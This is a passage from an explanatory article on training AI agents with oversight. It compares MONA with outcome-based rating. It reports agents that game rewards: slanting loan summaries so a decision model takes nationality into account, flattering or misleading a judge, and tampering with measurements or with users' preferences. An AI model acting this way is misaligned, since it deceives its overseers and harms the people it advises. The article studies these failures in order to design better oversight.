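Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a simple model trained to recognise good and bad behaviour. The best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had about 1,500 training steps, compared with around a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to cheat or to do the task.

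MONA also doesn't prevent flattery, because a chatbot can mislead its judge in a single reply and immediately be rewarded with the judge's approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining MONA with methods that help people evaluate individual answers.

### Who should look ahead

Liang and colleagues want raters to see outcomes because an assistant can manipulate what people expect. Farquhar and colleagues object that rewarding outcomes encourages an agent to find long strategies that people don't understand. They tested this in the loan task by basing the approval given to the agent on what happened when a separate, fixed model made the final decision. The cheating returned, as the agent learned to slant its summaries so that this model took nationality into account.

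That experiment measured the outcome badly, because its rewards favoured biased decisions. In the shopping task, the outcome was whether the product had the feature the customer needed. Seeing the outcome helps when it is a fact that matters to the person and that the agent can't alter. It does harm when the agent can tamper with the measurement, as with the camera, or with the person's preferences, as in the recommender simulation.

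When an agent gives advice, raters should therefore see the consequences and judge them by the needs that the advised person stated beforehand. When an agent acts over many steps and could interfere with how people measure its success, it is safer to reward each step according to a person's prediction of its long-term value. In both cases, the person judging the agent should be the one to assess long-term effects, using information that the agent didn't supply.

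This is hardest to arrange when the agent knows much more than its judge. A shop owner can tell that a refund will keep a customer, but may not see why an unusual contract would pay off in three years. The owner then has to turn down some good plans or approve some without understanding them. Neither group has measured how much a real business would lose by turning down good plans.
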